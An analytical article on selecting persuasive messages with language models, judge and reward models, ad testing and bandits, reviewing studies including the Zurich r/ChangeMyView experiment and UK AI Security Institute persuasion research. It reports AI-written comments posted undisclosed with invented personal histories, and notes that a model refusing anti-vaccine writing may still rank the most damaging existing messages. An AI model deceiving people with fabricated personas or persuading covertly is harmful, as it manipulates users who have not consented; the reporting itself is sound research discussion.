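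GPT-4's accuracy also varied by group, as it did broadly well across the American public but somewhat better for white and Republican samples. Bickley expects simulations to be weakest on new issues, fast-moving events, and communities with little presence in online text. A smoking ban is an old and much-discussed subject, so simulations should work relatively well for the charity.

Ashokkumar and colleagues surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks, then tested several of them on their archives. One use was choosing which intervention to run, which is what the charity wants to do. One risk was misuse, so they tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley notes that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccine messages and still help someone find the most damaging ones in an existing set. A request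 to rank such messages may look harmless, because a health agency could make the same request to decide which rumours to answer first.

### Choosing between similar messages

The charity's 20 appeals are all for the same policy, and language models have done much worse at this kind of comparison. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, found 1.57 million pairs of tweets by companies and other organisations. The tweets in each pair came from the same account, no more than 45 days apart, and had similar content but different numbers of likes. Most of the models tested were barely better than chance at predicting which tweet in a pair would get more likes. The same models were much better at writing persuasive tweets than at recognising them.

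Labruna and colleagues used a smaller and more argumentative set of texts, 807 pairs of comments from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The two comments in each pair replied to the same post and were similar in topic, but only one had won a delta. Language models that saw only the comments picked the winner 54% to 57% of the time. When the models also saw the original post, they were right 59% to 62% of the time.

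The best results came from splitting the judgement into parts. A language model analysed each comment for six persuasion strategies, such as justification, simplification and attacks on reputation, and scored each one. A small neural network, trained on other pairs from the forum, then used these scores to predict the winner. It was right for 61% to 65% of pairs, depending on the language model. The six strategies include distraction and manipulative wording, so a comment can score higher by misleading its reader.

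Accuracy on pairs translates into the correlation ρ that determines the gain from selection. If scores and true effects both follow a bell curve, a scorer ranks a random pair correctly with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The table uses this to estimate what the charity gets from the best of its 20 appeals when the average appeal has an effect of 1 point and the spread of true effects is 0.5.

| Pairs ranked correctly | ρ | Expected effect of the chosen appeal |
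|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.16 | 1.15 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 1.29 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 1.42 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.66 |
| 82% | 0.84 | 1.79 |

A judge that is right 55% of the time still adds 0.15 points, which may be worthwhile when scoring costs a few cents. The correlation in the 2024 working paper would add much more, 0.79 points, if it applied to the charity's appeals.

It may not apply, because part of that correlation may come from predicting which subjects are easier to persuade people about. Suppose true effects vary 1.6 times as much between experiments as within them. A scorer that perfectly predicted each experiment's average effect, but none of the differences within experiments, would have an overall correlation of 0.85, yet the charity would gain nothing by using it.

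How far this explains the *Nature* result depends on how much effects vary within experiments. With the spreads that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated between messages (3.42 points) and between issues (2.32), knowing only the issue would produce a correlation of about 0.56, so a scorer that reached 0.85 would also have to predict much of the variation between messages. The 70 experiments in *Nature* probably differ from each other more than ten American policy issues do, so more of the correlation there could come from the easier task of predicting differences between experiments.

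The megastudies are the best available test because they compare many treatments that share a goal, and their lower correlations fit the explanation. Lippert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 within one experiment, which seems to count against it, but that experiment was about emotions and gender, and its effects may have differed in more obvious ways than those of 20 appeals for a smoking ban.

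Models may also look bad at ranking similar messages because the outcomes are noisy. Each effect in the *Nature* study is an average over many participants, while a delta records the decision of one person. Suppose one comment has a 5% chance of changing the poster's mind and another has a 2% chance. When exactly one of them wins a delta, even a judge that knew the true chances would pick the winner only 72% of the time. By that standard, 65% is a better result than it looks. Likes on tweets are noisy too, and they record whether people enjoyed a tweet, which may have little to do with whether it changed their opinion.

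Both explanations are probably partly true. Telling them apart would take an experiment with many versions of one message, each read by enough people to measure its effect well. Until the charity has such data for its own appeals, it should plan for a ρ closer to 0.3 than to 0.85.

All these tests used old models, and newer ones may be better judges. Still, the results from Labruna and colleagues suggest that a stronger model is not enough for accurate judgments. When the models saw only the comments, o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, got 55.5% of the pairs right, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, got 56.7%. Both did better when they also saw the original post. Whether an argument works may depend largely on facts about the reader that no model can find in the argument's text.

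### Training simulators on past experiments

The simulations so far used general-purpose models without further training. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models specifically to simulate participants. The models learned to predict individual answers from a dataset of 2.9 million answers, given by 400,491 people in 210 social science experiments. On experiments left out of the training, the best model matched the distribution of human answers 36% more closely than the same model did before this training.

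The charity would benefit from only part of this large improvement. A simulator can match the distribution of answers better just by learning how people use survey scales, for instance that many choose 0, 50 or 100. This makes the predicted answers more realistic but does not help identify which appeal has the larger effect. To find out whether the training helps with selection, the charity would have to check how well the simulator ranks messages within a single experiment.

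Companies are also interested in using simulators to replace A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a page or product to different users. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) reviews this work. Early studies found that simulated users matched people fairly well on average but differed systematically from them as individuals. Later systems narrowed the gap by giving the model more detailed profiles and more context, and the most recent ones use AI agents to act out the whole experiment.

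### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich used a judge model to choose persuasive messages for people who did not know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used accounts on r/ChangeMyView to post comments written by language models and find out how often the comments changed people's minds. *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract, describes the method and first results.

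The system worked in several steps. A model first filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the language models might not have. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the models saw only the title and text of the post.
- In the personalised condition, they also got the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
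- In the community-style condition, the comments came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on earlier comments that won deltas.

The system generated 16 candidate replies for every post, using a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B in the first two conditions. A judge model then chose a winner through a single-elimination tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful or unethical content, and a semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes.

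The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded posts that were later deleted by their authors, which left 478. Personalised comments won a delta 18% of the time (95% interval 13% to 25%), generic ones 17% (12% to 23%), and community-style ones 9% (5% to 14%). Human comments won one 3% of the time. The personalised comments also had a higher success rate than 99% of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Among the experts in this group, who had each already earned at least 30 deltas, the personalised comments outperformed 98%.

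Personal information made no detectable difference, since 17% and 18% are well within each other's margin of error. The community-style model did about half as well as the others, even though it was trained on comments that had worked. All three conditions used the same number of candidates and the same kind of tournament, so selection did not make up for weaker candidates.

Every AI comment had gone through the tournament, so the gap between 3% and 17% doesn't measure what selection adds. If the candidates' true success rates had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a judge with ρ = 0.7 would raise a first-answer rate of about 11% to 17%, and a judge with ρ = 0.3 would raise a rate of about 14% to 17%. A useless judge would also give 17% if the first-answer rate was already 17%. The researchers could have distinguished these cases by replying to some posts with a random candidate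 instead of the winner. But an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 14% and 17% would have required about 2,300 posts in each group, far more than they had.

The comparison with people has weaknesses as well. The researchers did not assign human users to posts at random, and many users comment without trying hard to change anyone's mind. More than half of the experiment's posts were deleted, which could have skewed the success rates if people who changed their minds were more or less likely to delete their posts. A delta is a public acknowledgement by one person, and there was no control group, so the figures are not persuasive effects in percentage points and cannot be compared with results from the experiments on policy opinions. The figures do show that selected AI comments could do very well on a real forum, where nobody was paid to read them. According to the abstract, no user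 voiced a suspicion that an AI had written the comments.

The forum's users had not agreed to take part. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers planned to tell the community only after it ended. When the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, they said it had broken their rule against undisclosed AI comments and that they would not have allowed it. They also listed comments with invented personal histories that had passed human review, including one written as a rape victim and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

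The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify the experiment. The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. The university formally warned the lead researcher, but at first it considered blocking the results disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. The researchers then decided not to publish their results. The university said that its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments on them begin.

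## Scoring replies with a model trained on changes of opinion

Unlike the Zurich experiment, a larger project compared selected replies with unselected ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a July 2025 preprint later published in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and others trained a scorer on recorded changes of opinion and used it to choose a chatbot's replies. They randomly assigned people to chat with a version that used this selection or one that didn't. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

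The project ran three studies in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 language models and 707 political positions. The studies had 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, so only 42,357 were different people. Participants first rated a position on a 0–100 scale, for example that the UK should reach net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They then chatted with a model instructed to argue for the position, and rated it again. They had to stay for two exchanges and could continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Most of the control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

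Each persuading model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Others included instructions to rely on facts and evidence, to tell stories, or to draw out the person's views before arguing. Study 1 compared models of different sizes and provided the data to train the scorer. Studies 2 and 3 tested the selection of replies.

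### How the scorer learned and chose

The scorer was a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained further on 56,283 conversations from study 1. They cut each conversation into stages, so that a chat of seven exchanges produced one example ending after the first exchange, another ending after the second, and so on. From each partial conversation, the model learned to predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be. The researchers also trained it on side tasks, such as predicting the participant's next message and whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs up, to stop it from memorising quirks of the training data.

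Nobody had measured the effect of any single reply, so the reward model had to learn from many conversations which replies tended to precede large changes of opinion. Each conversation provides very little information about this. The study's standard errors imply that people's final answers had a standard deviation of about 15 points after adjusting for their starting opinions. If the true effects of conversations have a standard deviation of 2 points, even a scorer that predicted every true effect exactly would explain less than 2% of the variance in individual answers.

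Models that predict changes of opinion normally have low accuracy on individuals. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) describes one that explained about 6% of the variation in changes of mind during conversations about donating.

In study 2, the persuading model drafted 12 replies to every message from a participant. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n selection. An average conversation had seven replies, chosen from 84 drafts. Study 3 used 20 drafts per reply.

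The reward model was trained on conversations in which replies were not selected, so it predicted each draft's effect as if ordinary replies would follow. It could favour a draft that tended to lead to a change of opinion later, such as a question about the person's main worry, but the system did not compare plans for the whole conversation.

### What selection added

Selection worked best on two open-weight models, the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The researchers had first trained both to chat, using 100,000 ordinary conversations. Choosing the best of 12 replies raised their persuasive effect by an average of 2.32 percentage points (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75). The gains were much smaller for models that companies had already trained extensively as chatbots. The table gives each model's effect in percentage points relative to the control group.

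| Model | Study | Unselected replies | Selected replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
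| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

The small Llama model gained 51%, which put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but it relied on a scorer that was also a GPT-4o model and scored 12 drafts at every turn. The researchers conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. Running everything on a laptop would require a small scorer that works about as well, which the experiment did not test. It would also require tens of thousands of conversations with recorded outcomes.

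For the company-trained models, the average gain was −0.08 points in study 2 (−1.05 to 0.88) and +0.80 in study 3 (0.33 to 1.26). These results do not clearly conflict, because study 2 had less than a quarter as many conversations with such models and its interval includes 0.80. Combining the two studies gives a gain of 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05). The larger number of drafts in study 3 probably made little difference, since going from 12 to 20 increases the expected gain by only about 15%.

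The differences between individual models are also uncertain. In study 3, each model's gain had a margin of error of roughly 0.9 points or more, so the table cannot show whether GPT-4.5 benefits more from selection than the older GPT-4o does.

### Selection compared with other methods

A better prompt achieved about as much as selection did on the open models, without extra computation. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the effect by 2.29 points over the basic prompt (1.84 to 2.75), from 8.34 to 10.60. The next best prompt, which let the model combine all the strategies, added 1.37 points. Some prompts based on psychological research did worse than the basic one. Drawing out people's views before arguing lowered the effect by 1.53 points, and appealing to their moral values lowered it by 0.78.

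Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64). In some conditions, the reward model was itself given the participant's age, politics, reasons for their opinion and other details. This added 0.89 points for the Llama models without imitation training (0.02 to 1.77), but 0.35 for the company-trained models in study 3, where the interval included zero.

The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training makes it 1.59 points more persuasive (1.07 to 2.13). Among company-trained models alone, the estimate was 0.32 and could easily be zero. Companies' later training appeared to matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the researchers believe the two are the same size. OpenAI has not published enough about the training to explain the difference.

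The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate successful conversations. They predicted each participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue and their personal characteristics, then kept the quarter of conversations whose outcomes most exceeded the predictions. Training on 9,270 of these added only 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69), and combining this training with selection worked about as well as selection alone.

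Noise could explain why imitation did so little. A conversation can change someone's opinion more than predicted because the arguments were good or because that person was unusually easy to persuade. If the true effects of conversations have a standard deviation of 2 points and individual answers have a standard deviation of 15, the quarter of conversations that look best are only about 0.3 points better than average. A model that copied them perfectly would gain no more than that. The reward model learned from equally noisy results, but it could compare successes with failures across the whole dataset, and the system then used it to look for replies well above average.

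Imitation did better in a later experiment on people, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). Training on persuasive text increased average attitude change by 73%, from 0.103 to 0.178 on that study's scale. However, the starting model had been trained on conspiracy material, so it may have had more room to improve than a general chatbot. The experiment did not support its hypotheses about preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that learning to produce the preferred answer does not directly maximise attitude change.

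To estimate the combined effect of all the methods, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, prompt, training and personalisation would be most persuasive. Each conversation's prediction came from a version of the statistical model that was not fitted to that conversation's result, which protects the estimate against the winner's curse. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, the average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among people who had initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2.

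### What the selected replies had in common

Across prompts, models and training methods, the more persuasive conditions usually produced more checkable factual claims. Each extra claim per conversation was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.30 points. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in effects across all conditions, and 75% among company-trained models.

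Selection also increased the number of claims, by 1.15 per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The reward model must also have rewarded something else, perhaps coherence or relevance to the person's last message. Accuracy fell slightly as the number of claims rose.

### How much the drafts varied

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* suggests that company-trained models gained less because their replies are more consistent, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. To examine this, the researchers measured how much the reward model's scores varied among each model's drafts.

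If a reward model's predictions are well calibrated, the standard deviation of its scores equals ρσ, where ρ is its accuracy and σ is the spread of the true effects. Scores that vary little could therefore mean that the drafts are equally persuasive or that the reward model predicts their effects poorly. Finding out which is true would require measuring how different drafts affect people.

Selection may have helped the Llama models mainly by removing bad replies. A lightly trained 8-billion-parameter model sometimes loses track of the conversation or repeats itself, and avoiding those replies would raise its average a good deal. A company's training already prevents most of these failures in a model like GPT-4o, which would explain why selection brought the small Llama model up to GPT-4o's level but barely improved GPT-4o itself. The 8-billion-parameter model gained more than the 405-billion-parameter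 one, as this explanation predicts, but the difference is within the margin of error.

The researchers also note that all the drafts at a given turn came from the same prompt. If the prompt told the model to tell stories, all 12 drafts were stories, and the scorer could not choose a list of facts instead. They did this to separate the effect of selection from the effect of the prompt, but it gave the scorer less variety to choose from. They therefore regard their result as a probable lower bound on what a reward model could achieve.

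A sender may gain little more from mixing prompts. The average effects of the eight prompts had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which is useful extra variety, but anyone who has read the study can get most of that benefit by always using the facts-and-evidence prompt, which was about 2 points better than the average of the eight. Choosing across prompts would add to this only if the scorer could identify the people, or the moments in a conversation, for which another approach works better. The small gains from personalisation suggest that such differences are modest.

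### From conversations to single messages

The gain of 2.32 points came from about seven successive choices, so it does not apply directly to the charity's choice of one email from 20. If every choice contributed equally, each added about 0.33 points. Choosing an email could add more than that, because an email contains the whole argument. The researchers tested 200-word messages only without selection, so the experiment provides no direct estimate.

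The scorer also has more information about the reader in a conversation. By the third exchange, the participant has explained their opinion and objected to some of the arguments, and the best reply depends on what they wrote. The charity's scorer has little information about individual readers and has to predict an average over thousands of them. However, the charity can spend a week testing its 20 emails on real people, while a chatbot has to choose a reply within seconds. The charity also scores its candidates only once for the whole mailing list, whereas chatting with 10,000 people under the conditions of study 2 would take about 840,000 drafts.

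Conversations had a larger immediate effect than single messages, but much of this advantage faded. In study 1, among people who also answered a survey a month later, the immediate effect was 8.80 points for a conversation with GPT-4o and 6.05 points for a 200-word message. A month later, the effects were 3.17 and 3.00 points. The researchers followed up only in study 1, before they introduced selection, so it is unknown whether the extra points from selected replies last any longer.

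When every turn is scored, the choice of what to reward also matters. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) studied this by training the persuading model itself, with another language model playing the listener. Rewarding only the final outcome led to full acceptance in 35.8% of test conversations at best. Adding a moderate reward for shifting the listener's beliefs at each turn raised this to 52.5%. Rewarding only belief shifts led to full acceptance in just 19.2%, because the persuader made the listener more receptive but often failed to get a commitment. Each version was tested in 120 conversations, with no human listeners.

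The reward model in the UK experiments avoided part of this problem because it predicted the opinion at the end of the conversation rather than the change after each reply. But it still predicted opinions, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found no link between attitudes and behaviour. This limits how useful the model would be to a charity that wants signatures.

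Training a new scorer on signatures might not help much either. In the same study, eight persuasion strategies raised petition signing by 16.2 to 23.7 points, while their effects on support for the petition differed by a factor of more than ten. If individual replies vary in the same way, choosing among them would help relatively less when the goal is action than when it is a change of opinion.

### What the comparison leaves open

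Random assignment makes the main result convincing. Participants with and without selection talked to the same models, with the same mix of prompts, about the same issues, so the 2.32 points are the effect of choosing replies with this reward model. Dropout rates differed slightly between conditions, but the results hardly changed when the researchers assumed that people who dropped out had kept their original opinions.

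The experiment cannot show how much the training on 56,283 conversations contributed, because no participants talked to a model whose replies had been chosen by GPT-4o without that training. If much of the gain came from removing weak replies, a general-purpose judge might have achieved a good part of it with much less effort. The researchers also did not vary the number of drafts within a study, so it is unclear whether 4 would have done nearly as well as 12, or whether 100 would have made the replies worse.

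The participants were paid volunteers, all from the UK, who talked to a chatbot as part of a survey. They could leave after two exchanges and most stayed longer, but they had signed up for a study. Weighting the sample to match the UK census in age, sex and education made little difference to the results on model size. But weighting cannot correct for how few people would choose to spend nine minutes discussing an assigned policy with a chatbot outside a study.

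These models are old, and newer ones persuade well without selection. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by some of the same researchers, models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 used the facts-and-evidence prompt and always sent their first reply. Their average effect in the first two studies was 13.9 points, higher than any model in the table achieved with selection. These figures are not directly comparable, because the table averages over eight prompts and the later experiment used issues that expert debaters had picked as easiest to argue. Limiting the models to the debaters' message length and typing speed reduced their effect by 4.2 points, a larger change than selection produced in any of the 2025 models.

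None of these 2026 experiments repeated the comparison between selected and unselected replies on people, so the gain from selection for current models is unknown. It could be smaller if their replies have become more uniform, or larger if a newer model makes a better scorer. Other groups would need their own data to measure it. Only 24 example conversations from the 2026 comparison with human experts were published. The rest were withheld, partly to protect personal data and partly because transcripts with recorded outcomes could be used to train persuasive models.

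## Testing messages on real audiences

A language model or a reward model can only predict how people will react to a message. The charity could instead test its 20 appeals on random groups of readers and send the one that did best. American political campaigns already choose advertisements this way, and one testing company's records show roughly how much it helps.

### What 617 campaign advertisements achieved

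Hewitt and colleagues analysed every relevant experiment that the company Swayable ran during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. In 146 experiments, 51 campaigns tested 617 video advertisements on more than 500,000 people. All the videos promoted Democrats or attacked Republicans. Campaigns could not keep disappointing results out of the archive, so the archive does not have the usual bias towards successes.

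Participants watched either an advertisement or an unrelated public service video, such as one about texting while driving. They then rated how likely they were to vote for a politician, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the effects in points on this scale.

| Elections | Average effect | Spread of true effects | Spread within experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
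| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.26 |
| 2020, other than president | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 2020, president | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Across the archive, the spread was on average 0.51 times the average effect, so it was not unusual for an advertisement to be 50% better or worse than average. The last column matters most for selection, because it compares only videos from the same experiment. Most of the spread remains in that column, so it does not come mainly from some elections being easier to influence than others. The middle row is the least certain, because its estimates are also compatible with no real differences between advertisements.

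Campaigns might not need experiments if they could recognise a good advertisement in advance. Hewitt and colleagues tested this using features of each video that academics or campaign staff consider important, such as its tone, its messenger, the emotions it appealed to and whether it offered new facts. Research assistants recorded these features, and 39 comparisons checked whether any of them predicted larger effects in every set of elections. Only one result was consistent. Pushier advertisements had larger effects on a politician's favourability in both sets of 2020 elections, though not consistently on vote choice. This result is hard to use because the assistants often disagreed about which advertisements were pushy.

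Features that predicted success in 2018 often failed to do so in 2020, so a scorer trained on one election's results could be out of date by the next. The reward model in the UK chatbot experiments avoided this problem because the researchers used it within months of collecting its training data. Test results do seem to last for a while. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed experiments that had tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart, and found that the advertisements that did better the first time tended to do better again.

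### Why testing favours rich campaigns

Hewitt and colleagues also simulated a Senate campaign that divides its media budget between testing advertisements and showing them. They assumed an average advertisement wins one vote for every $200 of airtime, each new advertisement costs $15,000 to produce, and each test participant costs $2.50. The campaign makes several advertisements, tests them, and spends the rest of its budget showing the one that performed best in the tests.

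When advertisements differed in effectiveness as much as those in the archive, the campaign won the most votes by spending 10% to 13% of its budget on testing. If they hardly differed, it did best by not testing at all. If they differed twice as much as in the archive, the best share was 13% to 17%.

At $200 a vote, a campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 votes without testing, and testing would add 1,581 (32%). With $5 million, it would win 25,000 votes without testing, and testing would add 15,197 (61%), almost ten times as many as with the smaller budget.

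Testing benefits larger campaigns more because a test costs the same whether the winning message reaches ten thousand people or ten million. Suppose two campaigns each produce ten advertisements and test each one on 2,000 people, for a total of $200,000. If the advertisements have an average effect of 1 point with a standard deviation of 0.5, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 35 points, the apparent winner will be about 41% more effective than average. A campaign with $1 million would have $800,000 left for airtime and gain about 660 more votes than it would without testing. A campaign with $5 million would gain about 8,900 more. The larger campaign could also afford to test more advertisements on more people, which would widen the gap.

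Hewitt and colleagues expect advertisements to have much smaller effects on television than in a survey, but their simulations assume that all the effects shrink in the same proportion. Nobody has tested this assumption properly. A survey taken straight after viewing could favour a video whose effect fades within days over one with a smaller but more lasting effect. Four of the eight researchers have a financial interest in Swayable, which sells the kind of testing that the results support. The others analysed the data independently and had permission to publish whatever they found.

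### What changes when writing costs almost nothing

A language model removes most of the $15,000 for text-only messages, such as the charity's email, but not the $2.50 per participant. If both campaigns in the example got their ten versions free, the poorer one would gain about 1,700 votes from testing instead of 660, and the richer one about 10,000 instead of 8,900. Cheaper writing helps the poorer campaign more in proportion, but the richer one still gains far more votes.

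Measuring small differences between messages takes a very large number of people. If answers have a standard deviation of 35 points and k people read each message, the standard error of the difference between two messages is

35 · √(2/k)

To bring this down to 0.34 points, the spread among the presidential advertisements, a campaign needs about 21,000 people per message. That costs $53,000 per message, or more than $1 million for 20 messages. Even then, a measured difference of 0.34 points could easily be due to chance.

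The charity can manage with less, because it only has to choose an appeal that is likely to do well. Suppose it has $50,000, enough for 20,000 participants, and its appeals have a spread of 0.5 points. The table shows its expected gain over an unselected appeal, depending on how many appeals it divides those participants among.

| Appeals tested | Readers per appeal | ρ | Expected gain (points) |
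|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The charity does best here by testing about ten appeals. If it tests 1,000, each has so few readers that the winner is mostly luck, and testing only two would work better. So a sender with a fixed testing budget gains little from a model's ability to write thousands of versions, unless the sender can discard most of them before the test.

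Predicted scores can help choose which messages to test. Suppose the charity generates 100 appeals, keeps the ten that a language model rates highest, and tests those ten on its 20,000 participants. If the model's ratings have a correlation of only 0.3 with the true effects, the expected gain rises from 0.41 to about 0.65 points. Ratings with no information would do no harm, since the test would start from a random ten. The charity may also use the live test to catch an odd message that the model has badly overrated.

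Asking people for their opinion before they read a message as well as afterwards also saves money, because much of the variation in answers comes from what people already thought. In the UK experiments, adjusting for starting opinions left a standard deviation of about 15 points. With that standard deviation, getting a standard error of 0.34 takes about 3,900 people per message instead of 21,000, and costs less than $10,000.

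### Changing the split while a test is running

In an ordinary test, the groups stay the same size until the end, so many people receive a weak version. A bandit algorithm sends more people the better versions while the test is still running. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler looking for the best-paying machine loses money trying the others.

Suppose the charity wants signatures from a mailing list of 10,000 people and has two emails. Unknown to the charity, 5% of recipients would sign after reading email A and 3% after reading email B. It first sends each email to 500 people and gets 25 signatures from A and 15 from B, which makes the probability that A is better about 95%. A method called Thompson sampling gives each email a share of the next batch equal to the probability that it is the best, so about 950 of the next 1,000 people get A and 50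 get B. The charity updates the probability after every batch, and soon almost everyone gets A.

If the results stay close to the true rates, the charity collects about 488 signatures. Splitting the whole list evenly would bring in 400. Testing both emails on 4,000 people and sending the winner to the other 6,000 would bring in about 460.

About one time in 20, email B would be ahead after the first batch by luck, and the bandit would then send this worse email to most people in the second batch. The algorithm usually recovers, but a small list may run out before it does.

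A bandit also needs results quickly. Signatures and clicks come in within hours, but the charity has to survey people to learn whether their opinions changed, and many won't answer. So commercial bandits mostly optimise clicks or purchases.

At the start of a test, a bandit has no data on which version is better, so it shows weak versions to some readers while it learns. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. It is especially serious for news, because an article may be stale within a day or two. In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) tried to solve it by starting the bandit with a language model's predictions. They used 17,681 headline tests from the Upworthy archive, with 277 million views and 3.7 million clicks.

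The predictions alone were not accurate enough to replace testing. GPT-3.5 picked the most-clicked headline in a test no more often than guessing would, and GPT-4 picked it about 38% of the time. The best method, a small Llama 3 model trained on other Upworthy results, was right 47% of the time.

Ye and colleagues combined these predictions with live results by treating each prediction as a small amount of earlier data. A predicted click rate of 1% can count as one click in 100 views or as ten clicks in 1,000. The second carries more weight, so it takes more views from real readers to change the estimate. The researchers used past tests to decide how much weight to give the predictions. Their bandit then scored each headline by adding its estimated click rate to a bonus for uncertainty, which shrank as more people saw the headline, and always showed the one with the highest score.

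Ye and colleagues compared the methods by replaying the archive. With few readers, the combined method got 8–9% more clicks than running an ordinary test and then showing the winner, and 6–7% more than a bandit without predictions. With more readers, these advantages fell to 4–5% and 2–3%, respectively, because live results gradually made the predictions unnecessary. Relying on predictions alone worked well with few readers but fell behind as the number grew. The system was not run on a live website, and the comparison counted only clicks, as the original tests did.

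A contextual bandit also learns which version works best for which kind of person. In *Leveraging Language Models and Bandit Algorithms to Drive Adoption of Battery-Electric Vehicles*, Namikoshi, Shamma and colleagues (2024) used one to pick two of eight themes, such as battery life or government incentives, for GPT-4 to address in a one-sentence appeal for electric cars. They tested the appeals only on simulated people. Appeals on the bandit's themes raised their liking for electric cars by an average of 3.39 points out of 100, compared with 3.04 when GPT-4 wrote without suggested themes. Choosing the themes at random did better than either, at 3.62 points.

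All these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the bandit had little data to learn from. It had only 1,000 trials to compare 28 pairs of themes for each of four groups, or about nine trials per combination. The uncertainty bonus was also far too large relative to the effects. On the algorithm's scale, a shift of one point counted as 0.005, while the bonus for a pair with nine trials was about 1.2, so the bandit was still trying pairs almost evenly when the experiment ended. The experiment is weak evidence about whether bandits can improve persuasion, but it shows that combining one with a language model doesn't automatically help.

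### Training a model on clicks

Meta has trained a language model to write advertisements that people are more likely to click. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, AdLlama, and a large experiment with it. AdLlama is part of a tool that suggests variations on an advertiser's own text. The advertiser chooses up to five versions, and Meta's delivery system favours the ones that perform best with users.

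The researchers began with old advertisements that had appeared in several wordings with the same image, title and target audience. They paired the wordings and trained a reward model to give a higher score to the one with the higher click rate. A reward model trained to predict click rates directly was worse at ranking similar texts. They then trained a language model with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly generates text, scores it and adjusts the model towards higher scores. The advertisements became too long, so the researchers added a penalty for length.

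In early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model trained to imitate selected examples. Over ten weeks, advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, or about 33 clicks per 1,000 views instead of 31. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, so the delivery system had more versions to choose from. This may explain some of the increase in clicks, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of better writing. The experiment also doesn't compare AdLlama with human writers, because both groups had an AI tool.

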